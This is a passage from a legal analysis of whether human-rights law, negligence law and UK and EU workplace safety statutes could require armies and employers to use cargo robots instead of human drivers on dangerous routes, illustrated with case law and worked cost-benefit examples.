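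The court accepted that parachuting is inherently dangerous but an ordinary part of military duty. It then set out the rule that matters most to the case for safer machines. A state that organises or authorises a dangerous activity must use a system of rules and sufficient control to ensure that "the risk is reduced to a reasonable minimum". If someone dies anyway, the state is in breach only if the rules or the control were insufficient, not if the death was caused by one person's negligence or a run of bad luck.

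Stoyanov's parents lost by six votes to one. They had not argued that the army's rules were defective, so the court mainly examined how the authorities had investigated the accident. The judges therefore stated the "reasonable minimum" standard without having to work out what it required of the Bulgarian army. In *Smith*, Lord Hope was wary of taking it much further. He thought that kind of control would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, on the ground where insurgents were planting bombs.

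Whether the army has kept risk to a minimum also depends on how the activity is defined. On a narrow reading, the activity is the one the army chose, here driving a pickup to the front, and the question is whether the army made the drive as safe as it reasonably could. On a wider reading, the activity is getting ammunition to a platoon, and the driver's presence is one of the risks to reduce. The parachute case does not help to choose between these readings, because nobody can train a paratrooper without a person jumping. In supply, the platoon needs the ammunition but does not particularly need the driver.

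### The state as employer

The Strasbourg court has also ruled on illness caused by long exposure to hazards at work. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the claimants were ship repairers who had been exposed to asbestos in a state-run yard, and relatives of a repairer who had died of cancer. The court held that the government knew or ought to have known of the danger from at least the early 1970s. It found that Malta had breached Article 2 in the case of the man who died, and Article 8, the right to private life, in the case of the others. Malta had legislated late and given workers inadequate protective masks.

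*Brincat* helps determine when a duty to use new technology would begin. The judges looked at what scientists had published and asked when a responsible government should have acted on it, rather than waiting for the Maltese government to admit the danger. By analogy, an army could not put off its duty by declining to read trial reports on ground robots. The analogy is imperfect because *Brincat* concerned knowledge of a danger, whereas armies have always known that supply runs are dangerous and only their knowledge of a remedy changes.

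In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the claimants were divers who had worked in the North Sea in the early decades of the oil industry and suffered lasting injuries. Private companies employed most of them, so the case is about the state as a regulator. Diving companies used different decompression tables, which set how slowly a diver must return to normal pressure, and some kept their tables secret for commercial reasons. The court found no breach of Article 2, but it found a breach of Article 8 because the authorities had not made sure that the divers received the information they needed to judge the risk. A soldier can't refuse an order the way a diver can refuse a job, so information is less useful to the soldier. Even so, *Vilnes* gives some support to the modest claim that an army should tell its drivers what it knows about the alternatives.

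Taken together, the cases let the driver's family argue as follows:

1. A supply run under drone attack is a dangerous activity that the state organises.
2. The army knows that the next driver faces a real and immediate risk of death.
3. The state must therefore reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum through its rules and its control.
4. A robot that is available and can do the run removes the driver's risk at a bearable cost.
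5. An army that sends the driver anyway, without a good reason, has left the risk above that minimum.

The first three steps have decent legal authority behind them. The fourth is a question of fact. The fifth puts Strawser's principle in legal form, and no Strasbourg judgment appears to have adopted it.

### The officer behind the shield

The European Court of Human Rights came closest to ruling on this point in *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), which supports the first two steps of the argument but makes the last one harder to establish.

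In March 2014 an anti-terrorist squad went to arrest a heavily armed man who had barricaded himself in his flat. The man killed an officer named Sharkov, who had a ballistic shield and a helmet, by shooting him just below the helmet. Sharkov's family complained that the squad had first gone in with handguns and small crowd-control shields that could not stop a rifle bullet. Two internal investigations found several mistakes, including poor reconnaissance.

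The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 2 protected Sharkov as it protects anyone else. The authorities had clearly known that his life could be at risk, and the judges were willing to call the arrest a dangerous activity organised by the state. But they held that the duty to protect life must not prevent states from requiring officers to take part in such operations, or make the operations unduly onerous to organise, and they found no failure to protect him.

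Some of the court's reasons would apply directly to a claim about robots. It said it was not its place to examine the equipment available to the squad, just as it does not tell governments how to divide a health budget. It also refused to consider, with hindsight, whether the police should have tried to persuade or trick the man into giving himself up. A family that says the army should have sent a machine is asking a court to do both, since a robot is equipment and also a different way of doing the job.

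The judges added that the officers were not "manifestly ill equipped", which suggests that a claimant might still succeed in a bad enough case. They also stressed that Sharkov had freely joined a specialist unit and must have known what that involved. A conscript driver has made no such choice, so this argument would be much weaker in Ukraine or any other country that drafts its soldiers.

The court also noted that better weapons for police officers can increase the danger to the people they are trying to arrest, so the state's duties to the two groups may conflict. An unarmed cargo robot may still endanger people along the road, but it protects the driver without making the army more lethal. A legal claim to such a robot is therefore easier to make than a claim to an armed one.

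The Strasbourg court was stricter on causation in *Ribcheva* than the Court of Appeal was in *Long*, where a real prospect of avoiding the deaths was enough. It dismissed several complaints because the failings lacked a "sufficient causal link" with Sharkov's death, and it considered it conjecture whether better reconnaissance would have significantly reduced the risk. A family would probably find causation easier to prove if the failing was not using a robot, because no driver would have been in the pickup if the robot had got through, whereas the effect of a better shield is uncertain.

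The family did win on the investigation. The ministry had kept its findings secret, and Sharkov's relatives first saw the main report more than five years and eight months after it was completed, when the time limit for suing had already passed. The court held that this breached Article 2. Relatives who want to know why an available robot was not used may find this part of the judgment more useful than the other.

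### Untested remedies

Lord Hope used *Hristozov v. Bulgaria* (2012) to show how much latitude states have in balancing one person's interests against everybody else's. The applicants were cancer patients for whom conventional treatment had failed, or relatives of such patients who had died. The patients had wanted an experimental product that no country had licensed. Bulgaria refused, and the Strasbourg court found no violation. Lord Hope thought that the competition between individual and state was "no less acute" when soldiers' lives are at risk in military operations.

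The comparison works well for a technology that is still being tested. If a state may refuse a dying patient a medicine because nobody has shown that it works, an army can presumably decline to rely on a robot that has driven itself in only a handful of combat tests. Most of Ukrainian units' use of autonomous navigation in late 2026 was still at that stage.

*Hristozov* applies less well to the remotely operated vehicles that Ukrainian brigades already use every day. The patients in that case also wanted the state to let them take a risk, whereas the driver's family complains that the state imposed one. Bulgaria did not cause the patients' cancer, but an army does send the driver onto the road. *Hristozov* therefore gives a ministry good reason to test a machine before buying it, but does little to justify leaving the machine in storage afterwards.

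### Soldiers as holders of rights

Lawyers have usually treated soldiers as potential violators of rights and have only recently considered the rights soldiers themselves hold. *Mind the Gap* (Mogutova 2020) found that no international court had ruled on soldiers' right to life during combat. *Pritchard v. the United Kingdom*, about a soldier shot dead in Iraq in 2003, could have produced such a ruling, but the British government reached a friendly settlement in 2014.

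The Council of Europe's governments have gone further than its court, though not in binding form. As Mogutova describes it, their 2010 recommendation on the human rights of the armed forces says that states should not expose soldiers to avoidable danger where it serves no clear and legitimate military purpose, or where the authorities have disregarded the threat to life. Taking ammunition to a platoon plainly has a military purpose, so a driver's family would rely on the second ground. Mogutova also doubts that proper training and planning could be a disproportionate burden for a state rich enough to mount a sophisticated operation overseas. That is a fair point about training but less convincing about equipment, because a rich army still has to choose between one life-saving purchase and another.

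The rules on fighting abroad have moved in the claimants' favour. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that states generally lack the control needed for jurisdiction during the active phase of hostilities, which lawyers called the "context of chaos" exception. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) describes the fear that this exception would place battlefield violence beyond the reach of human rights law. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), however, the court's Grand Chamber held Russia responsible for a pattern of military attacks on Ukrainian territory. Strasbourg Observers (2025) called the judgment a watershed for the Convention's reach over the conduct of hostilities.

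Both judgments were about people on the other side of the fighting, whereas *Smith* had already brought a state's own soldiers within its jurisdiction. The 2025 ruling therefore adds nothing directly to the driver's rights, but a ministry will now find it much harder to argue that the Convention stops applying once heavy fighting begins.

A government could still try to suspend Article 2, which the Convention allows only for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". A drone strike on a military supply truck is usually lawful, so a ministry might argue that the exception covers the driver's death. The family would reply that its complaint is about the army's own failure to protect the driver. No court seems to have settled this.

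### Three drivers

Suppose drones kill three British drivers on the same road in a future war, for three different reasons. Paragraph 76 of *Smith*, which excludes high-level political decisions and actions in direct contact with the enemy, treats the three deaths very differently. No court has decided a case about robots, so what follows is inference from the judgments above.

The first driver dies because a minister funded air defence instead of cargo robots. The family's claim is the weakest. The decision was high-level and closely linked to policy, which makes it the clearest case for exclusion under *Smith*, and *Ribcheva* supports the same conclusion. The family could cite *Öneryıldız* and argue that the robots were cheap relative to the protection they would have given. It could also argue that an army without them was manifestly ill equipped. That would be difficult while many armies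 have few such vehicles, but it might get easier as they become ordinary equipment.

The second driver dies while forty robots sit in a depot. The ministry bought them for this kind of run and shipped them out, but no one arranged to train operators or send the machines forward, and over six weeks drones hit several pickups. This driver's family has the strongest claim. The ministry had already decided to buy the robots and spent the money, and nobody at the depot was fighting. The army knew of both the danger and the remedy, as the authorities did in *Öneryıldız*, and its failure looks like the insufficient control described in *Stoyanovi*. It also comes close to what the 2010 recommendation calls disregarding a threat to life.

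The strength of the claim depends largely on why the army did not use the robots. If the staff were keeping them to evacuate the wounded, a court would almost certainly respect that choice between lives. It would probably also respect a finding that local jamming made the robots useless. The claim is strong only if there was no reason, or none that anyone considered at the time. The evidence of that will be in the army's own files, so the *Ribcheva* ruling on secrecy would help the family.

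The third driver dies because a commander sends a pickup although a robot is ready beside it. This death is harder to bring under Article 2 than the depot case, though most people would probably see it as the worst of the three failures. If the commander was in contact with the enemy, *Smith* excludes the claim. If not, Lord Hope would still allow commanders on active service "the widest measure of appreciation". The family also faces the rule in *Stoyanovi* that one person's negligence does not put the state in breach, so it would have to show that units habitually sent drivers, or that the army had never told commanders when to use the robots. The complaint would then be about the army's system, much like the second driver's.

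### Germany's armed drones

German politicians argued in parliament for years about a similar duty, the *Fürsorgepflicht*, which is an employer's duty to look after the people who serve it. Section 31 of the Soldiers Act places a duty of this kind on the federal state. Supporters of armed drones said this duty required the state to give its troops the best available protection. They often cited Good Friday 2010, when the Taliban ambushed a German unit near Kunduz in Afghanistan and killed three soldiers. In 2020 the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, argued that a drone already watching over a patrol should be able to fire on the patrol's attackers.

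The Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, withheld their agreement that December. Their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans did not deny that the state should protect its soldiers, but he objected that the line between defending them and killing by joystick was very thin. Both sides accepted a duty to the soldiers but disagreed about what else armed drones would change, which was in effect a dispute about Strawser's "other things being equal".

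A new coalition led by the Social Democrats accepted the protective argument in its agreement of November 2021, promising to allow armed drones under binding conditions. In the same agreement, the coalition rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control. It thus applied the duty of care to a remotely operated weapon but not to a fully autonomous one. In April 2022 parliamentary committees approved the purchase of missiles for Germany's leased Heron TP drones. The duty gave legislators a reason to act but no deadline, and German troops had left Afghanistan nearly a year earlier.

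## The case for a duty in negligence

The German duty of care sets no deadline for providing safer equipment. In a negligence case, the judge has to decide whether the equipment was due by the day of the accident, because the family claims that a careful employer would have had it by then. Judges have decided this question for ships' radios, X-ray machines and ear protection. Combat immunity could end a soldier's claim before a judge reaches the question, so the reasoning applies most directly to employers and decisions that the immunity does not cover.

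### Two tugs and a weather forecast

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. Two hours earlier, the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of winds "becoming fresh to strong". Neither master heard it. Each had his own radio aboard, but it did not work, and the tugs' owner had never checked it. A gale hit the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey, though the crews survived.

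In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner argued that the trade had not yet generally adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand (1932), writing for a federal appeals court in New York, rejected this defence. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent practice, but wrote that it could not be the legal test because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. The case against the owner was stronger because a radio cost little, was fairly reliable if maintained, and gave a warning that the tugs could not get in any other way.

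Radios may already have been common on tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*, which lawyers often cite as a case in which a judge condemned an entire trade. Hand said that only one company supplied its tugs with sets, but according to Casebriefsco's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge had found that the use of radio on coastal tugs was almost universal. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, reports that William Landes, Richard Posner and Richard Epstein went back to the record and concluded that at least 90 per cent of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Hand's statement could be consistent with these findings if most of the sets belonged to the tugs' masters.

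In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand remarked that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices, but his decision did not depend on that remark, because he found no settled custom either way. He decided only that where some operators think a device necessary and others do without it, a court may say that the others were "too slack". A soldier's family suing an army could rely on that decision if comparable armies already used cargo robots every day. If none did, the family would have only the remark.

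### Burden, probability and loss

Fifteen years later Hand put the same idea into algebra. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reduced what the barge's owner could recover, because it should have had someone aboard during working hours. His test has three terms:

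- **P** is the probability that the accident will happen without the precaution.
- **L** is the loss if it does happen.
- **B** is the burden of taking adequate precautions.

Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. B covers more than money. Hand wrote that the barge must not be the attendant's prison, so the loss of an evening ashore counted as a burden. For an army, B would include smaller loads and the operators a robot takes away from other work.

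### Robots on a dangerous road

Suppose an army has to decide whether robots should replace drivers on one road. All of these figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The army makes 200 supply runs a year on the road.
- A driver dies on 1 crewed run in 100.
- The loss from a death is £2 million.
- A robot costs £30,000 and gets through on 75 per cent of its runs. On the rest, the enemy destroys it and a driver has to make the run after all.
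- Operators' training and a workshop cost £600,000 a year, however many runs the robots make.

Without robots, two drivers die in an average year. With them, drivers make only 50 runs, so the robots prevent 1.5 deaths, valued at £3 million. The army loses 50 robots, which cost £1.5 million, and pays £600,000 for training and the workshop. The burden (B) of £2.1 million is less than the expected loss prevented (P × L) of £3 million, so on Hand's test it is negligent to keep sending drivers.

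| What changes | Burden (B) | Loss avoided (P × L) | Negligent to send drivers? | Where the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2.1m | £3.0m | Yes | – |
| Price rises to £60,000 | £3.6m | £3.0m | No | £48,000 a robot |
| Reliability falls to 60% | £3.0m | £2.4m | No | 66% of runs |
| Only 50 runs a year | £0.98m | £0.75m | No | 80 runs a year |

Reliability matters most, because a less reliable robot saves fewer drivers and the army has to replace it more often. A drop of nine percentage points in reliability changes the answer, whereas the price would have to rise by 60 per cent. The number of runs also matters, because the cost of training and the workshop is fixed. A quiet sector that needs one run a week might therefore not justify robots, even if each run is as dangerous as on a busy road. The answer also changes if the road is safer than assumed and fewer than 7 drivers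 die in 1,000 runs.

The example favours the ministry by ignoring the pickups that the robots would save. Its value for L is also crude, since £2 million is a convention and a judge would be unlikely to put a price on a driver's life. A price of £60,000 would not necessarily give a civilian employer a good defence, because the burden would then exceed the loss avoided by only a fifth, which is hardly the gross disproportion that the "reasonably practicable" test requires.

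Suppose now that the robots are equally likely to be 60 or 90 per cent reliable, and nobody knows which. If the army buys without testing, it gains £2.4 million a year if the true figure is 90 per cent and loses £600,000 if it is 60, an average gain of £900,000. If it runs a conclusive trial first, it buys the robots only if they are 90 per cent reliable, and gains £1.2 million on average before paying for the trial. The trial is therefore worth up to £300,000 in the first year alone. An army that refuses to spend £50,000 on one is careless under Hand's test, whatever the trial would have found, so negligence law independently supports a duty to consider safer machines.

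Landes and Posner objected to *The T.J. Hooper* that a trade would probably already have adopted any device worth much more than it costs. Hemel replies that nobody may have paid to find out what the device is worth. In his model, a radio costs 7, and a tug owner without one expects to lose 10 from accidents. The radio is equally likely to reduce that loss by 9 or by 1, an average of 5, so the owner does not buy it. Learning the true figure costs 2, which would raise his expected total cost from 10 to 11, so he does not investigate either. Three owners who shared the cost of the study would all come out ahead, but each would prefer the others to pay. An army has much less of an excuse, since it runs the whole fleet and keeps the benefit of whatever it learns.

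### What a British employer has to know

English law addresses similar questions through the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co v English* (1937), a miner was walking out at the end of his shift when someone started the haulage machinery, which crushed him. The House of Lords held that the mine's owner was still responsible for safety after delegating it to a competent manager. The duty covers how an employer organises a job as well as the condition of its tools. A driver's family could therefore argue that sending a person with every load is part of the system, and that a careful employer would have reviewed that practice.

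*Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefolds* (1968), or *Stokes v GKN*, sets out how much an employer has to know. A toolsetter whose work regularly soaked his clothes in mineral oil died of cancer caused by the oil. The factory's doctor knew of the risk but had neither warned the men nor arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick found the company liable. He said an employer may follow a recognised and general practice that has worked without mishap for a substantial time, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad". Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it. An employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. Much like Hand, Swanwick said the employer should weigh the likelihood and gravity of the injury against the effectiveness, expense and inconvenience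 of the precaution.

The ministry could hardly defend crewed supply on a road under drone attack as a practice that had worked "without mishap". The practice is general, but it kills people, and everyone involved knows it. The dispute would be about whether, given newer knowledge of robots, the practice was clearly bad by the date of the death.

The UK Supreme Court showed in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) how patient English judges can be on that point. Mrs Baker had lost hearing after years in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory where the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels. Scientists came to understand that lower levels would harm some workers, and the claimants argued that employers should have acted on this sooner. The court found for the employers by three to two and restored the trial judge's decision (UKSC Blog,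 *New Judgment*, 2011). Cetnik and Keen's *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court* explains to insurers that the average employer was not in breach for exposing workers to less than 90 decibels without protection before 1 January 1990.

The majority judged employers by the official guidance of their own time, without hindsight. The Court of Appeal had taken the same approach in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), about two patients left paralysed after a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which seeped in through invisible cracks and contaminated the anaesthetic. Nobody knew of that danger at the time, so the hospital was not negligent.

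*Baker* probably hurts a driver's family's claim more than *The T.J. Hooper* helps it. If the army's doctrine says that drivers carry supplies, and no official guidance says otherwise, a judge could well treat the doctrine the way the court in *Baker* treated the 1972 code. The family would answer that the code came from a government department independent of the knitting firms, whereas the ministry writes its own doctrine. Rules that an employer writes for itself are weak evidence that it took care.

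### Where American and English judges part

Hand treated custom only as evidence, while Swanwick protected employers who followed it unless the practice was clearly bad. The gap is smaller than the quotations suggest, because later American courts, as Landes and Posner observed, have generally not followed Hand in rejecting the custom defence outright. English judges have condemned common practices too. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1953), a window cleaner fell after a sash dropped onto the fingers he was holding on with. The House of Lords held that his employer should have worked out a safer method, even though cleaners commonly worked this way.

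Posner later argued, as a judge, that an industry's custom deserves more weight when the potential victims are its customers, because they can take their business elsewhere or demand a lower price for bearing the risk. The same reasoning might extend to workers who can ask for higher pay for dangerous jobs. It hardly fits soldiers, who cannot negotiate over the risk of a particular route or resign on the morning of a mission.

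The two countries also balance risks differently. Hand's formula "is not part of English negligence doctrine", according to Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), although she thinks it makes explicit a balance that English courts already strike without the mathematics. English judges also give separate weight to the social value of what the defendant was doing. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firefighters hurrying to free a woman trapped under a vehicle carried a heavy jack on a lorry not equipped to hold it. The jack slipped and injured one of them. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, because the chance of saving a life justified the risk. A ministry would certainly cite *Watt* if the platoon was running out of ammunition, but the case would be less help in justifying a decision to send drivers with routine loads for six months.

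Hand's judgments are of little help to American soldiers, because the US Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950) stops them from suing the government for injuries that arise out of their service. His reasoning is more likely to help a British claimant, who could cite it in an English court, though the judge would be free to reject it.

### The doctor who ignores the machine

The most careful legal arguments about a duty to use machines concern medicine. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, claim that once a machine diagnoses a condition demonstrably better than doctors do, American malpractice law will require hospitals to use it. They assume the machine makes fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, without making more of the other, such as false alarms. A hospital that still relied on people alone would then fall below the standard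 of care whenever its doctors missed something the machine would probably have caught.

The case for a duty draws on how quickly earlier medical devices became compulsory. In 1910 a court in Washington State would not treat failure to take an X-ray as automatically negligent. By 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failure to X-ray an injured eye could establish a basic case of negligence. Automatic defibrillators went from the first clinical articles to standard equipment for emergency crews in only about ten years, once a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them in 1988. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession did not require it at that age. No American court has come closer to applying Judge Learned Hand's remark that a whole trade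 may lag in adopting new devices, but other courts did not follow the decision directly.

Cost did not prevent this. An MRI scanner can cost up to $3 million, yet failing to use one is malpractice in many cases, because the hospital spreads the price over thousands of patients. The cost of the workshop in the supply example is spread in the same way.

Froomkin and colleagues do not welcome the duty they predict. They fear that hospitals would stop training specialists, that machines would then learn mostly from other machines' diagnoses, and that nobody would be left who could spot the errors. They want the law to require a doctor's meaningful participation. Their 2025 chapter in *Robot Law* republishes the argument. An army has a similar reason for caution, because if it stops training drivers for dangerous roads, it may have nobody able to drive them when the enemy jams the robots.

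Berz disputes the prediction for England. She argues that a machine's better average performance cannot create a duty by itself, mainly because patients and doctors differ. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, or may do badly with a particular patient. In her view, regulators must also have approved the machine, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, must have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information about how it works to judge when to trust it. If all of that is in place, a doctor who does not use the machine should have to explain why, and unease alone is not a good enough reason.

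Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor in England is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, though under *Bolitho* (1997) a judge may reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. A ministry might argue that courts should defer in the same way to responsible military opinion. If so, the family would need to show that the case for crewed runs had no logical basis, which is difficult while officers can point to the jamming of uncrewed systems and the small loads they carry.

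The reasons for caution in medicine apply only partly to military supply. A doctor who follows an opaque diagnosis gives up a judgment that the patient relies on. Replacing a driver with a cargo robot involves no such loss, and it keeps the driver from being killed in the vehicle whether or not anyone understands the robot's neural network. Opacity becomes a problem only when the robot chooses its own route, because commanders then need to know when it will get lost or run into someone.

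Berz's requirement of endorsement is harder to apply to robots. NICE is separate from the hospitals that face the claims, but the natural equivalent for a robot is the army's own process of testing equipment and accepting it into service, which the ministry controls. A ministry could avoid the duty by never endorsing anything. Under *Stokes*, an employer is responsible for what it ought to know as well as what it does know, which partly solves this problem.

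### Would the robot have got through?

Even if the army was careless, the family must show that a robot would probably have prevented the death. The tug owners lost on this point because the evidence was unusually good. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater after a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast. The nearest equivalent for a robot is the record of other robots on the same road that week. If three in four got through, the family will probably succeed.

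If each robot in the example cost £5,000 and got through only 40 per cent of the time, the burden would be £1.2 million and the loss avoided £1.6 million, so the army would still be negligent to leave the robots unused. But on any given day the robot would probably have failed. The ministry could therefore be negligent all year and still argue in every case that the driver would have had to go anyway.

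The family could reply that a driver who set out an hour later, after the robot's loss, would have faced the ordinary risk of 1 in 100 and so would probably have survived. The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Chester v Afshar* (2004), brought by a patient whose surgeon had not warned her of a small risk and who would have had the same operation on another day. She won by three votes to two, but the majority departed from the usual rules of causation to protect a patient's right to choose. A soldier under orders has no such choice, so a family should not count on the same exception.

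Missing records may help the family's case more. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the Court of Appeal looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had not taken the noise measurements that the law required. Berz would extend this approach to users of AI systems who fail to keep required records. Courts could then apply it to an army that lost its robots' mission logs. Applying it to an army that never tested a robot would be harder, since the family would first have to establish that the army had a duty to test.

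### Too early, or only for the keen

Courts can also make a device compulsory too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, mental disability and cerebral palsy. Froomkin and colleagues describe how later studies undermined those predictions while courts kept enforcing the practice through malpractice verdicts. A judge who looked only at a few successful robot runs in 2026 could make the same mistake with autonomous navigation. This risk justifies delaying the duty until the machines have been tested, but it does not excuse an army that neither buys nor tests them.

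The remaining difficulty is that the law may treat the most careful employers worst. In *Baker*, the trial judge held two large knitting companies liable from 1985, five years before the average firm, because they had understood the danger earlier. By the same logic, an army that studies cargo robots creates evidence that its drivers' families can use against it, while an army that does no such research can claim to be an average employer. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) identify a related problem in *Torts and Innovation*. Where courts use custom as the benchmark, an employer that harms someone by trying something new cannot cite custom in its defence, but one that follows common practice can.

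The duty to keep abreast of developing knowledge narrows this gap, because an employer cannot choose to stay ignorant indefinitely, but the five years in *Baker* show that some gap remains. For a ministry, the word "average" has little meaning. Britain has only one army, so a judge would have to compare it with allied armies or simply ask what it knew. A ministry that has watched Ukrainian brigades use ground robots every day would struggle to claim, as a small factory might, that it had never heard of the risk.

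## Workplace safety laws that already require removing people from danger

Safety statutes apply as soon as an employer plans the work, whereas a negligence claim can begin only after someone has been harmed. For a few dangerous jobs, British statutes already forbid employers from sending a person when there is a reasonable way to do the work without one. Their drafters were not thinking of robots, but a robot that can do the job makes it much harder for an employer to justify sending someone.

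### Tanks, silos and roofs

The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997 cover tanks, silos, sewers and similar enclosed places where a worker might suffocate, drown, burn or collapse from heat. Regulation 4 bans anyone from going in to work "unless it is not reasonably practicable to achieve that purpose without such entry". An employer must therefore justify sending a cleaner into a tank before considering how to make the visit safer. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise says employers should avoid entry, for example by working from outside, and need a safe system of work if they cannot. Its leaflet on confined spaces suggests remotely operated flails for clearing blocked silos and cameras for inspecting vessels.

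For tanks, Regulation 4 settles whether the activity to be made safe is the employer's chosen method or the job itself, a question the Strasbourg cases leave open. The regulation refers to the purpose of the entry, so the activity is getting the tank clean, and the employer has to justify the worker's presence inside.

The Work at Height Regulations 2005 take a similar approach to falls. Regulation 6 forbids work at height where it is reasonably practicable to do the work "safely otherwise than at height". A surveyor who can inspect a roof with a camera drone will find it harder to justify using a ladder. The alternative must be safe, so a drone that might drop onto a crowded pavement would not qualify. The employer must also take account of a risk assessment, which amounts to something like a duty to consider safer machines.

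These rules cover particular jobs. The Confined Spaces Regulations do not apply below ground in a mine, on board ship or to diving operations, and no equivalent rule covers driving down a dangerous road. Other work falls under the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. This is the same test, but the general duty contains no presumption that workers should stay out of the dangerous place.

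Since October 2013, an injured worker has generally had to prove negligence, because Parliament removed the right to sue for breach of workplace safety regulations alone. Inspectors do most of the enforcement, and they can prosecute an employer for exposing people to a risk even if nobody is harmed. A prosecutor would only have to show that the robots would have reduced the risk to drivers over the year, which avoids the difficulty a driver's family faces in proving causation when the robots are unreliable.

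### What "reasonably practicable" demands

The leading explanation of the test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The board had not supported that stretch, and it argued that it could not be expected to shore up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the "money, time or trouble" of averting it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must make this calculation before the accident.

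An owner can win on this test, as one did in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954). A roof fall had killed a man in a gypsum mine because of a geological fault that nobody had encountered there for many years. The House of Lords held that the owner did not have to prop the whole roof against so remote a danger. By contrast, the danger is frequent and well known on a road where drones hit a pickup every few weeks.

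The cost of buying equipment counts in deciding what is reasonably practicable, so an employer cannot defend itself just by saying that it does not own a robot. Section 40 of the 1974 Act also requires an accused employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An employer that never tested robots will struggle to prove that they were not worth using.

### The supply road under the stricter test

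In the earlier example of 200 supply runs a year, the army had no duty under the Hand formula to use robots when they cost more, failed more often or had too little work. In all three variations, the burden was at most about 30 per cent greater than the loss avoided, so the statutory test would probably still require them.

How far the burden may exceed the benefit is uncertain. HSE has never fixed a multiplier. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and its guidance on cost-benefit analysis starts from that figure. The table applies that factor, changing one assumption at a time.

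| Assumption | Value in the example | Hand formula excuses sending drivers | Factor of three excuses sending drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a robot | £30,000 | Above £48,000 | Above £168,000 |
| Runs that robots complete | 75% | Below 66% | Below 37% |
| Runs a year | 200 | Below 80 | Below 16 |
| Drivers killed per 1,000 crewed runs | 10 | Below 7 | Below about 2.3 |

Under this test, the quiet sector with one run a week needs robots, although it did not under the Hand formula. But at the limits in the last column, the army pays £6 million for each driver it saves. If armour elsewhere could save a life for £2 million, the same money would save three people. The test compares each precaution with the risk it removes, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to compare precautions with each other. HSE does not accept inability to pay as an excuse. That rule is harder to defend for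 an army, which cannot stop doing dangerous work as a company can.

The ministry would also have a legal argument against the factor of three. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the case about noise in knitting factories, Lord Mance rejected the Court of Appeal's view that an employer must show at least substantial disproportion. He called this an unjustified gloss on the statute and thought the statutory test largely matched the common law duty of care. HSE still applies a gross disproportion test. A court that followed Lord Mance would probably move the limits back towards the Hand formula's.

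### The European list and the American clause

The European Union's Framework Directive of 1989 (89/391/EEC) applies the same idea to nearly all work. Article 6 requires employers to follow certain principles when they choose safety measures, including "adapting to technical progress" and "replacing the dangerous by the non-dangerous or the less dangerous" (EUR-Lex, 2008). An employer may therefore have to replace a once-acceptable method when a safer one becomes available. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, employers also may not make workers pay for their own protection.

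The principles don't specify how much safer or cheaper a machine must be before employers must use it, and no reported judgment appears to use them to require a particular machine. The European Commission argued that Britain's "reasonably practicable" test was too lenient on employers, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. Britain copied the principles into the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which remained in force after Brexit.

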